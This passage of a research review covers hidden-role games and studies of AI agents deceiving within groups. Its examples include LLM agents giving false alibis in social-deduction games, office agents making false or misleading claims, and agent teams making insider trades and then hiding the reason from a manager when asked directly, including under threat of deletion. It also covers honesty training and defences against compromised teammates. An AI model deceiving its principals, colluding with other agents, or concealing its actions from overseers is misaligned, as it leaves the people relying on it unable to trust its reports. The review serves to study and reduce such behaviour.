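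The timing of moves matters too. Suppose the players choose secretly in turn and can talk publicly between turns. After the first player has chosen, the second can announce a random digit for all the others to play. If the first player is the adversary, it has already made its choice, and the team wins half the time. The value is therefore at least 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10 without private messages.

### An election with three cards

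In the second example, three players each get a card, two marked "loyal" and one marked "disloyal". After a public discussion, everyone votes for a winner. If someone gets a majority, that player's team wins. Otherwise, the disloyal player wins.

If the loyal cards are identical, the disloyal player can behave exactly like a loyal one. The others then learn nothing from the discussion and can only elect someone at random, so they win 2/3 of the time.

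Now suppose one loyal card has a star on it and the other a circle. These marks have no function in the rules, but they let the loyal team win every time. Each loyal player announces its mark, so if the disloyal player also claims one, two players will have claimed the same mark. The loyal players then elect the player who claimed the other mark. If the disloyal player claims neither, they elect the player who claimed the star, who must be loyal because nobody else claimed it.

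The marks give the loyal players related information that the adversary lacks. The players could not have arranged this themselves before learning their roles. A designer might get the same benefit by giving trusted agents distinct credentials, unless an attacker can steal the credentials along with the agent.

### The price of hidden roles

Carminati and colleagues define the price of hidden roles as the loyal team's value when roles are public divided by its value when they are hidden. For a given way of drawing teams, the highest possible price is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely division into teams. If two of five players are adversaries and all pairs are equally likely, each pair has probability 1/10, so the price can be as high as 10.

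If the team's payoff is never negative, the price can't exceed 10, because the team can always guess at the start who the adversaries are and play as if the guess were correct. The guess is correct one time in ten, and the team then does as well as if roles were public. The price reaches 10 in a game where all the players must immediately name the two adversaries, and the loyal team wins only if all its members name the right pair. There is no evidence to go on, so even a mediator can only guess.

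With one adversary among five players, hidden roles can reduce the loyal players' chances of winning by at most a factor of five. The reduction is smaller in most games. In matching pennies, four loyal players who knew one another could privately agree on a digit and win half the time. Hidden roles reduce their chances to 1/6, a factor of three.

### Exact solutions of Avalon

*The Resistance: Avalon* is a popular board game of this kind. With five players, three belong to the resistance and two are spies who know each other. In each of up to five rounds, a leader proposes two or three players for a mission and everyone votes on the proposal. The players on the mission then secretly choose success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. The resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed ones.

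Optional roles change who knows what. Merlin is a resistance member who knows who the spies are, except for Mordred, a spy whose identity Merlin doesn't know. If the resistance completes three missions, the spies can still win by guessing who Merlin is. Percival, another resistance member, knows which two players are Merlin and a spy called Morgana, but not which is which.

A player could face at least 10⁵⁶ different situations in five-player Avalon. Carminati and colleagues shrank the game enough to solve it exactly by using the mediator and several proofs that certain moves are unnecessary. The table gives the results for ideal play with private messages.

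| Special roles | Three missions succeed, five players | Spies then guess Merlin, five players | Resistance wins, five players | Resistance wins, six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | – | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, Mordred | 66.9% | 38.7% | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 50.0% | 44.4% | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 90.5% | 38.3% | 55.8% | too large to solve |

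The first two results for five players have simple explanations. Under ideal play, the resistance gets three attempts to send all three of its members on a mission together. Without special roles there are ten possible trios, and a failed mission may rule out only the trio that went on it, so the resistance succeeds 3/10 of the time. If Merlin reports the spies to the mediator, the spies can add at most two false reports, and three attempts are enough to test all three reports. The spies can then win only by guessing who Merlin is, which they do one time in three. They would have the same chance if the teams were public, so hiding the teams does not reduce the resistance's chance of winning in this version.

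When both spies are Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing useful. The resistance still wins 27.8% of games, more than the 3/10 × 2/3 = 20% one might expect, because a unique card is valuable in itself, as in the card election. If only one player, A, claims to be Merlin, A is loyal and only six trios remain possible. The mediator sends A and B with C, then with D, then with E, and succeeds half the time. B goes every time too, because if only A did, the spies would know that A is Merlin. The spies guess Merlin correctly a third of the time if the first mission succeeds and half the time if a later one does. The resistance therefore wins 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18 of games, or 27.8%.

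Most of the other optimal strategies are complicated random mixtures that Carminati and colleagues expect people would find inscrutable.

One informed loyal player also makes a large difference in Mafia, a game where a secret minority kills a citizen each night and everyone votes by day on whom to eliminate. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel argued in *Mafia* (2008) that the two sides have comparable chances of winning when the number of mafia members grows with the square root of the number of players. Yao pointed out in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) that their main theorem did not guarantee this, and supplied one that did. If the citizens have even one detective who can check players' identities, the mafia needs a fixed share of all the players to have a comparable chance of winning.

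### DeepRole: ruling out the impossible

DeepRole, which Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, learned to play five-player Avalon with Merlin by playing against itself. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments: ten pairs of spies, multiplied by three possible Merlins and two possible assassins (the spy who makes the final guess). After each public event, it multiplies each probability by how likely each player's behaviour would be under that assignment.

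This calculation is flawed because it considers the players one at a time. Suppose a two-player mission fails. If both players were loyal, each would have chosen success, so neither player's assumed behaviour looks suspicious on its own. DeepRole therefore adds a logical check that sets the probability of any impossible assignment to zero. Here the check excludes the three pairs of spies in which neither spy was on the mission, leaving seven possible pairs.

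DeepRole chooses its moves using counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from computer poker. It plays through possible continuations many times and shifts towards actions that would have done better. It can't search to the end of the game, so 45 neural networks estimate the resistance's chances from later positions. The method provably approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player games with opposed interests, but has no such guarantee with five players. The version with neither the logical check nor the networks' specially designed output layer was the weakest in tests between versions.

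Serrino and colleagues also had DeepRole play on a popular Avalon website. Everyone knew which players were programs. The human players could chat, but DeepRole neither read nor sent messages. The table shows how often the fifth player's side won.

| Fifth player's side | DeepRole joins four DeepRoles | Human joins four DeepRoles | DeepRole joins four humans | Human joins four humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
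| Either | 46.9% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| Resistance | 34.4% | 25.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| Spy | 65.6% | 57.8% | 67.4% | 59.7% |

DeepRole did better than a human in every comparison, but it joined four humans in only 80 games. Its overall lead of 12 points in those games is about twice the standard error, and its separate leads as resistance and as spy are too uncertain to prove much.

When all five players were DeepRole, the resistance won 34.4% of games, about half the 66.7% it could secure with ideal play and private messages. Part of the gap is probably because DeepRole cannot talk, though mistakes on both sides also affect the win rate.

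### Hidden Agenda: learning whom to vote out

Players in Avalon choose from a short list of moves, but *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game in which agents have to judge each other by how they move around. It resembles Among Us, which *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later used to train language models. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. A vote begins when a crewmate witnesses a freezing attempt from outside the beam's range, or after 200 steps without one. The vote lasts 25 steps, during which the agents see one another's votes and can change their own. Removing a player requires at least half of the final votes.

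The researchers first trained a standard actor-critic agent. In all ten runs, the impostor ended up winning most games by freezing the crew. They then made two changes that used the true roles during training only. The critic received every player's role and distance, and each agent had to predict the others' roles from its own memory. The ten new runs ended in three different ways:

- In three, crewmates usually won by voting out the impostor.
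- In two, they usually won by collecting enough fuel.
- In five, the impostor still usually won by freezing them.

In the runs that crewmates came to dominate, they learned to predict roles early. Once one side was winning quickly, the other had too few successes to learn from, so small early differences could decide a whole run. Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, though not Nash equilibria.

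In the runs that crewmates won by collecting fuel, they formed pairs that stayed close together and tended to vote alike. Human players of Among Us use the same buddy system, since a partner can accuse an impostor who attacks. The crewmates also seemed to use votes as a simple language. In one game, the crew wrongly removed the pink player after an unclear incident. Later, the green player survived an attack and voted for the impostor at nearly every step until the purple player joined in, giving them a majority.

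The evidence for pairing comes from only ten games, and partners may have voted alike because they saw the same things. The same agent also played the impostor throughout each run, so even though its colour changed from game to game, crewmates could have learned its habits instead of how to recognise an impostor in general.

### Learned signals and learned disguises

In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) gave agents playing Werewolf, another name for Mafia, a public channel where villagers could send signals with no built-in meaning before each vote. In nine-player games, the villagers won 4.4% of the time without signals, 19% with one bit each and 45% with nine bits. Replacing each of the nine bits with a symbol that had nine possible values lowered the win rate to 19%, so a larger vocabulary did not help by itself. With 21 players, nine bits raised the villagers' win rate from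 42% to 98%.

The werewolves, however, followed fixed scripts and never learned, so the villagers were in effect choosing their code after their adversaries had committed to a strategy, which is the order a password needs to work. A werewolf might have stood out simply because it couldn't use the code. Brandizzi and colleagues did not analyse what the signals meant, so the results don't show how well such a code would work against werewolves that could learn to imitate it.

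Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, trained both sides together and concentrated on the spy. Their method, D-BOS, applies the idea behind LOLA to what others believe instead of how they learn:

1. The spy estimates what each other player believes about its role, and updates the estimates by Bayes' rule after each of its own actions.
2. A critic learns how much game reward tends to follow from each combination of beliefs.
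3. Training favours actions that lead, one or more steps later, to beliefs with a higher predicted reward.

With this method, a spy could learn to hide from the resistance while making itself recognisable to its partner. The deception bonus from Rescue the General, by contrast, is based on the assumption that looking innocent is always good.

In a five-player version of Avalon without Merlin, spies trained with ordinary PPO won 34.3% of games, and those trained with the deception bonus won 24.3%. D-BOS spies won 55.7% when they modelled each observer's view separately, and at most 42.3% when they used their own view in place of everyone's. Sane and colleagues conclude that built-in deception goals are brittle. The ten-point gap between the deception bonus and ordinary PPO is only about as large as its standard error, so it is weak evidence that the bonus does harm. The 21-point gain from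 D-BOS over PPO is much clearer. In Rescue the General, results with D-BOS varied too much to show a reliable improvement.

Sane and colleagues tested their spies only against opponents from the same training, so the spies may have learned to fool those players in particular. The spies could also have played better. In the exact solution of Avalon without special roles, the resistance wins only 30% of games even with private messages, so two spies who played perfectly would win at least 70%.

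## Do language-model agents deceive when they work in groups?

A spy in Avalon has to mislead the other players to win, so a language model that lies in that role is only following the rules. Games like this can test how well a model deceives, but they are weak evidence about whether it would mislead a colleague or a manager without being asked to.

### Games that reward lying

Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, was an early example. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then write down their moves in secret. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, describes how one part of Cicero learned to choose moves by reinforcement learning, without any dialogue. Another part, trained on human games, handled the conversation, and an encoding of the intended moves connected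 the two.

Cicero's developers trained it to be honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) concluded in their survey, *AI Deception*, that it still deceived other players. Cicero can deceive even if its messages match its plans when it sends them, because another player may keep relying on a promise after Cicero has chosen a different move.

Hoodwinked is a text game in which one player secretly kills the others and the survivors vote on whom to banish. OpenAI's GPT models often killed a player when nobody else was in the room, then gave a false alibi or blamed someone else. Larger models killed more often and were more likely to talk the group out of banishing them.

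Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, looked more closely at what such agents say by running 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, controlled all four to eight players in each game. The prompts explained the rules and each role's goal. In meetings, the agents discussed for three rounds, then voted on whom to eject.

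Google's Gemini model classed 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as vague or evasive, 2.2% as false and 0.7% as concealing something. The other 6% were missing or unreadable. No type reliably predicted who won, and the overall mix did not differ significantly between winning and losing games. Vague statements, for example, made up 93.4% of the total in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones.

Evasive talk was more common in games with more ejections, and Milkowski and Weninger interpret it as a response to social pressure. But longer games have more meetings, and so more evasive talk and more ejections, which could explain much of the correlation.

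The machine labelling is a bigger problem, because the human check on it was too small to show whether Gemini can detect lies. Two people labelled a sample of 50 utterances, agreeing with each other 73% of the time and with Gemini 86% of the time. But if only 2.2% of utterances are false, a random sample of 50 contains about one false one. There is also no label for an honest remark, even though the analysis includes innocent players. A crewmate who says "I didn't really see what happened" may be telling the truth, so the 91.2% may include a lot of ordinary hedging.

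The lack of a link between lying and winning is also hard to interpret. There were so few false statements that even a fairly large benefit from lying could have gone undetected. All the players were copies of one fairly old model, and Hoodwinked suggests that stronger models deceive more successfully.

### Rating liars and detectives separately

A model that lies well in the game Among Us may be bad at spotting other liars, and its overall win rate combines the two skills. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, therefore gave each of 18 models two ratings, one for deceiving as an impostor and one for detecting impostors as a crewmate. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. Elo has no maximum, so ratings can keep rising as models improve.

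A post also titled *Among Us* reports that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. If this holds outside the game, a team of strong models would not necessarily be good at noticing when one member misleads the rest.

But an impostor can also win by killing players where nobody can see, without persuading anyone. Mirakhor (2026) designed the AmongUs-X benchmark to distinguish winning this way from winning by deceptive talk. It covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. Agents report their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, so researchers can check whether an impostor's words changed anyone's mind.

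Agents can also deceive through their movements. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside the 3D game Minecraft, where models see images of their surroundings and move freely. The researchers distinguish one verbal kind of deception, which happens in meetings, from five non-verbal kinds, which happen while players carry out tasks. Agents have much less opportunity for the non-verbal kinds in a text-only game.

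### Training crewmates to listen and persuade

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model to hold discussions in the game Among Us without any examples of human discussions. Each game had four crewmates and one impostor. Plain reinforcement learning gave the crewmates little feedback on what they said, because the main reward came at the end of the game.

The researchers therefore had the environment ask every living crewmate, before the discussion and between messages, whom it would vote for. They used the answers in two ways:

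1. **Listening.** Training raises the probability p that a crewmate gives to the true impostor, using the loss −log p. A crewmate that gives the impostor a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22.
2. **Speaking.** A crewmate earns the change in the living crewmates' total belief in the true impostor. If their probabilities were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, the speaker earns 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5.

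During training, the impostors' speaking reward was reversed, so they were rewarded when crewmates became less sure of the truth. The deception bonus in Rescue the General is similar.

The full method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with plain reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Against impostors that also kept learning, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

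When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent in meetings and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. This strategy works only until the impostor learns to stay silent too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the team could not rely on a private convention.

The trained crewmates also lied to one another, often making up evidence and saying whatever was most likely to persuade the others to vote out the real impostor. An invented sighting can get as much reward in training as a real one, and like the false report about the bridge, it can benefit everyone on the team. But unlike the trainer, a crewmate in a real game doesn't know who the impostor is, so the same habit can get an innocent player ejected. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder also tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes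 helped the impostor.

### A game without an assigned liar

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models in a game where players can gain by misleading the others, but none is assigned to do so. Four agents must each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is deadly. An agent alone with food scores 2, two agents sharing get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. An agent that enters the deadly room loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone does.

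If everyone avoids the deadly room and the agents spread out, two of them score 2 and two score 1, for a total of 6. If the informed agent takes a food room and lets another agent walk into the deadly room, three agents can score 2 while the fourth loses a point, for a total of 5. A warning is therefore better for the group, but the informed agent gains half a point on average by keeping quiet, because it gets a certain 2 instead of an average of 1.5.

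Each model was the informed agent in 49 of the 392 games, always with three other models. Casey and colleagues classed the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of games. The rate was 100% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 and for Grok 4.6, but 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were not less deceptive.

These figures depend on a broad definition of deception that includes saying nothing. Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else in the deadly room. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the deadly room to another agent. Only one game fell into the category for false statements about a room or what the agent knew. The models mostly misled others without saying anything false, as Llama did in Among Us.

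Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok. The researchers think deception fell because the other agents started asking who knew. A direct question makes it hard to mislead by omission, so the informed agent has to admit what it knows or lie. Admissions and lies both became more common. Games in the false-statement category rose from one to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information.

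The announcement also made honest warnings more effective. In the original game, at least one agent entered the deadly room in 81% of games when the informed agent openly identified it. Agents that questioned an honest warning entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for agents that didn't. Once everyone knew that someone was informed, an agent entered the deadly room in only one of the 229 games in which the informed agent was honest.

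Models in a group can also accept false claims too readily. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gave each agent a different part of the evidence about a story and had the group work out what happened. When one agent had instructions to give false testimony, the share of the other agents' votes that went to a planted wrong answer rose by 44 percentage points.

Four Bridges is still a game, and its prompt tells agents to maximise their score and tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret. A model could reasonably take this as permission to withhold what it knows, so the results don't show that it would do the same in a real work task.

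### Office agents with a secret to keep

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) created a more realistic conflict in a simulated company. Four employees have their personal AI agents divide up the next round of work. One task needs a data scientist and Bob, an engineer, while the other needs a data scientist and a product manager. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in private messages that they won't work with Bob because he has harassed them. Their agents can read these messages but have instructions not to reveal anything private. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for concrete reasons.

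An agent that tries to keep its employee away from Bob can't tell the whole truth, keep the secret and get the work assigned as its employee wants at the same time. It can still be honest by refusing to explain itself or by accepting the task with Bob. Nobody tells it to lie, and it has no score to maximise.

Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, with 140 agents in the roles of Alice's and Carol's representatives. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

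| Behaviour | Agents |
|---|---|
| Made a false claim, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task | 41 |
| Made no false claim, but gave a true fact as if it were the real reason | 66 |
| Did not deceive, usually by declining to explain | 28 |

In total, 79% made false or misleading claims. These claims rarely solved the problem, because both agents usually tried to get the same task and neither gave it up. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid assignment.

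Two closed models made false claims less often, Claude Opus 5 in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. Claude still misled others with true statements in 11 cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of its 20. But in another version, Alice's agent could accept a flexible meeting and then present it as a fixed commitment, and GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually just offered to move the meeting. The same model can therefore look honest or deceptive depending on how easy it is to find a plausible excuse.

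The open models' written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first noted that the claim was untrue, and 18 of those then dismissed the objection, for instance by deciding that the claim was not really a lie. About 30 of 100 agents made false claims whether or not they were instructed never to lie on the employee's behalf.

Instructions about confidentiality had a much larger effect. When the prompt didn't mention confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. That share fell to 29% with the ordinary instruction and to 1% with a strict one. The share of agents that deceived no one also fell, from 38% to about 20%. An instruction that protects one person's privacy can therefore make an agent less honest with everyone else if they keep asking for reasons.

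Taraz and colleagues designed the situation to produce this conflict, so the 79% figure is not an estimate of how often office agents mislead people. The agents also worked for employees with competing wishes.

### One trader or a team of three

The agents in a simulated investment firm have the same employer and the same task, but they may share a reason to mislead their manager. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, used this setting to compare one agent with a team of three. Public information suggests holding on to a certain stock, but a private tip reveals that the company is about to announce a merger. Buying shares because of the tip would be insider trading. Each run has up to three stages:

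1. The agent or team decides whether to buy.
2. If it buys, it reports its reasons to the manager.
3. If the report hides the tip, the manager asks directly whether the agent or team knew about the merger beforehand.

In the team version, Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena makes the decision and writes the report. Each agent sees what the earlier ones wrote.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times per model with one agent and 100 times with a team, for 14,000 runs in each setting. Another language model judged the results.

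| Stage | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the insider trade | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hides the real reason, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Keeps hiding it when asked, if it hid it at first | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Does all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Most of the increase in deception comes from teams making more trades (the first row). Multiplying the three stages for a team gives 0.682 × 0.914 × 0.998 = 0.622. If teams had still made those trades but hidden the reason only as often as single agents did, the result would be 0.682 × 0.908 × 0.965 = 0.598. The extra trades therefore account for about 29 of the 31 percentage points. Agents that made the trade almost always hid the reason, with or without teammates.

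The gap was largest when the firm threatened layoffs, closure and possibly the deletion of the agents. Single agents made the trade in 41.5% of these runs and teams in 95.6%. When agents under this threat were instructed to be honest and never to use inside information, single agents traded 10% of the time and teams 91%.

The ruthless instructions encourage agents to "cheat, lie, deceive, break laws", so Onyame and colleagues aren't quite right that no prompt told the agents to deceive the manager. A quarter of the runs use those instructions, and excluding those runs lowers the rate of sustained deception to about 21% for single agents and 55% for teams. The gap between the two is slightly larger than it is across all runs, so the main comparison doesn't depend on the ruthless instructions.

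The cause of the gap is less clear. Before Elena decides, Maya has passed on the tip and Noah may have recommended buying. A single agent has the same facts but no colleague's recommendation. The team version therefore adds agents, specialised roles and a possible recommendation all at once. A useful control would give a single agent a recommendation to buy. If it then traded as often as Elena does, the recommendation would matter more than the group.

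The order in which the agents speak doesn't seem to be the main reason why the groups deceived more. Onyame and colleagues also let three agents based on the smallest Llama model discuss the decision openly for two rounds. Under the threat of closure, the rate of sustained deception was 24% for one agent, 85% for the chain of three and 78% for the discussion group.

### Are groups ever more honest?

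In three of the seven models, teams that made the trade hid the reason less often than single agents did.

| Model | Trades: one agent | Trades: team | Hides the reason after a trade: one agent | Hides the reason after a trade: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.0% | 87.5% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.2% | 78.6% | 86.7% | 96.4% |
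| Gemma-3-12B | 48.3% | 56.0% | 93.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.7% | 70.3% | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 89.6% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-70B | 14.7% | 56.2% | 77.8% | 95.0% |

The drop is about ten points for both Gemma models and only 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. This doesn't show that teammates make an agent more honest, because teams also traded in many cases where a single agent would have refused, and an agent that trades reluctantly may be more willing to admit it. Even for the Gemma models, deceptive reports were slightly more common in teams than with single agents across all runs, because teams made more trades.

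Group size by itself had little effect on how often models broke their promises in Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026). Frontier models publicly announced what they would do in simple games and then chose their actions. The overall rate of broken promises differed by less than 3.3 percentage points between groups of three and groups of five. In three of the games, the researchers tried groups of up to ten and found no clear trend.

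They call these broken promises lies, but most models did not mention breaking a promise in their written reasoning. An agent that makes an honest announcement and then picks the action with the highest payoff has not planned to deceive anyone, although the others may still lose out. Written reasoning can leave things out, so the models could still have deceived deliberately.

The announcement in Four Bridges is the clearest case of a group making its members more honest. It changed what the other agents knew and asked about, while the number of agents stayed the same. The traders' manager also asked a direct question, but only after the agents had hidden the tip, and they almost always kept hiding it. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that it may be better to ask agents what they know before they have something to cover up.

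### Training agents to be honest

Onyame and colleagues tried to reduce deception with a two-step method called PACT, using general examples of honesty and none about insider trading:

1. They fine-tune each model on 10,000 examples in which an assistant reveals a harmful hidden goal or admits that it was dishonest earlier. The smallest model in each family then becomes a fixed teacher.
2. Each model writes its own answers to about 9,800 other prompts. At every word (more precisely, at every token), training moves its probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between them.

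Suppose a prompt asks whether an assistant misled someone earlier, and the honest answer is yes. If the model gives "no" a probability of 80% and "yes" 20%, while the teacher gives "no" 10% and "yes" 90%, the divergence between them is 1.36. If the model shifts to 20% for "no" and 80% for "yes", the divergence falls to 0.04. Because the model trains on its own answers, the teacher corrects it in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The teacher can be much smaller than the model, as when an 8-billion-parameter Llama teaches a 70-billion-parameter one.

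| Sustained deception, as a share of all runs | Before training | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Team of three | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Team of three, under threat of closure | 87% | 51% | 28% |

The second step helps beyond the extra data it provides. When the researchers used all of the roughly 20,000 examples for ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest Llama model, sustained deception by teams under threat fell only from 28% to 26%. With the second step, it fell to 7%. The models kept most of their other abilities, losing at most about three percentage points on any of three standard tests.

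The results vary widely by model and instruction. After both steps, sustained deception by teams ranged from 3.8% for the larger Gemma model to 30.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. For the smaller DeepSeek model, the rate rose slightly in the second step, from 10.8% to 11.7%. Under the threat of closure, the full training cut the team rate from 80% to 3% when the instructions were ethical, but only from 92% to 36% when the instructions put profit first. With profit-first instructions, teams still made the trade 62% of the time and hid the reason in about four-fifths of those trades. Much of the improvement therefore came because teams made fewer trades and had less to hide.

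The judging is convincing for the untrained models, since a person who checked 700 of their runs agreed with every label. But that check included no runs after training, when answers may be harder to classify. All seven models are much weaker than today's strongest models, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on those.

Casey and colleagues tested two other honesty methods on Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, with three copies of Google's Gemma 4 as the other players. One method fine-tunes the model to prefer honest answers even when small changes to its inputs push it towards dishonest ones. This cut deception from 86% to 6%. The other method, called steering, shifts the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, without retraining, and at full strength it eliminated deception.

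Honesty reduced the informed agent's reward. The agent got a food room to itself in 80% of games before either method was used, 37% after fine-tuning and 27% with full steering. Some of this drop may be due to speed rather than honesty, because the Gemma agents could act faster than the informed agent once it had warned them.

Full steering also helped the other agents more than fine-tuning did. With full steering, none of the other agents entered the deadly room. After fine-tuning, at least one entered it in 22% of games, although the informed agent openly identified the room in 94% of games. The fine-tuned model's warnings were shorter than the steered model's, and 37% of the agents that heard them expressed doubt, compared with 4% of those that heard the steered model's warnings.

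## What keeps a team working when a member may mislead it?

The simplest protection is to ask several agents the same question. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If one of the five instead knows the truth and always reports the opposite, the majority is right only when at least three of the other four are, which happens 82% of the time. With two such members, all three honest agents have to be right, which happens 51% of the time, so the team would do better to trust a single honest agent. Adding honest voters helps slowly. A team of nine with two liars is right 85% of the time.

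A member that always lies is easy to catch if the team later learns the correct answers. A more careful liar votes last and lies only when the other four are split two against two. The majority is still right only 82% of the time, the same as with a constant liar, because the liar's vote makes no difference in any other case. But the careful liar is right in 85% of its votes, the best record in the team, so a team that gave more weight to members with good records would give it the most.

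Computer scientists call such a member Byzantine, after a puzzle from 1982 about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. The term covers any member that may behave arbitrarily, either because of a fault or because an attacker controls it.

### Voting among language models

In the classical result, a team that must reach agreement by passing messages can tolerate Byzantine members, who may tell different members different things, only if they make up fewer than a third of the team. A team of seven can therefore tolerate at most two. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that language-model agents working on school mathematics problems kept consensus in most networks even when six of seven members were malicious. The paper also proposed weighting each answer by its sender's confidence.

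Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, point out that this weighting assumes the malicious agents are honest about their confidence. They also note that its earlier tests used only ten hand-picked problems. Their alternative ignores what senders say about themselves:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer for correctness.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives.
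3. Among the answers it scored below its own, it throws out the worst, up to a fixed number F.
4. It writes a new answer using the ones that remain, and the process repeats for six rounds.

Every agent needs enough neighbours for useful information to get through after step 3. The table shows results for teams of seven agents who could all talk to each other, with F set to 3. The adversaries gave a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. The last two columns show how often the majority of the honest agents was right after talking.

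| Problems | Team | One strong agent before talking | Weighting by stated confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 adversary | 68% | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 adversary | 74–78% | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | 4 strong (GPT-5.6-sol), 3 adversaries | 100% | 10% | 93.3% |

Weighting by stated confidence is clearly unsafe, but the case for the alternative is weaker than the gap between the last two columns suggests. On HMMT-25, all four honest agents solved every problem before they talked, so a plain majority vote on their first answers would have been right every time, and talking could only lower their accuracy. The alternative did more good on MATH-500, where it also raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55%. It needs 91 language-model calls per question, compared with seven for a plain vote.

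The only attack Lee and colleagues tested was also aimed at the older method. It relied on false claims of confidence, which don't work on receivers that ignore them. An adversary that knew about the scoring would instead write wrong answers that looked convincing. Every team they tested had at least one adversary, so the results don't show what drawbacks the method has for an entirely honest team.

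A Byzantine member may be able to make a team fail without persuading it to accept a wrong answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language models that included some Byzantine members had to agree on a number that an honest member had proposed. The groups that failed usually never reached agreement, and only rarely agreed on an invalid number.

### Training against a compromised teammate

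Voting works for questions with a single answer, but it doesn't suit a team of robots that each do a different job. The mediator described for hidden-role games would protect such a team in theory, but only small games can be solved exactly. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead train the team to keep working when a member may mislead it.

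They add a hidden type for each agent to the usual Dec-POMDP. Type 0 is loyal. If an agent has type 1, an adversary's action replaces the one its own policy chose. Nobody else sees the types, so each loyal agent keeps a belief b(θ | h), the probability of each assignment of types θ given its own history h. Its policy π should achieve

max over π of Σ_θ b(θ | h) × (min over π̂ of V_θ(π, π̂))

where π̂ is the adversary's policy and V_θ is the team's expected return. In words, the agent assumes the worst about what a compromised teammate would do, but weighs that by how likely it is that the teammate is compromised. Earlier methods used a fixed probability in place of b, or treated every teammate as an enemy.

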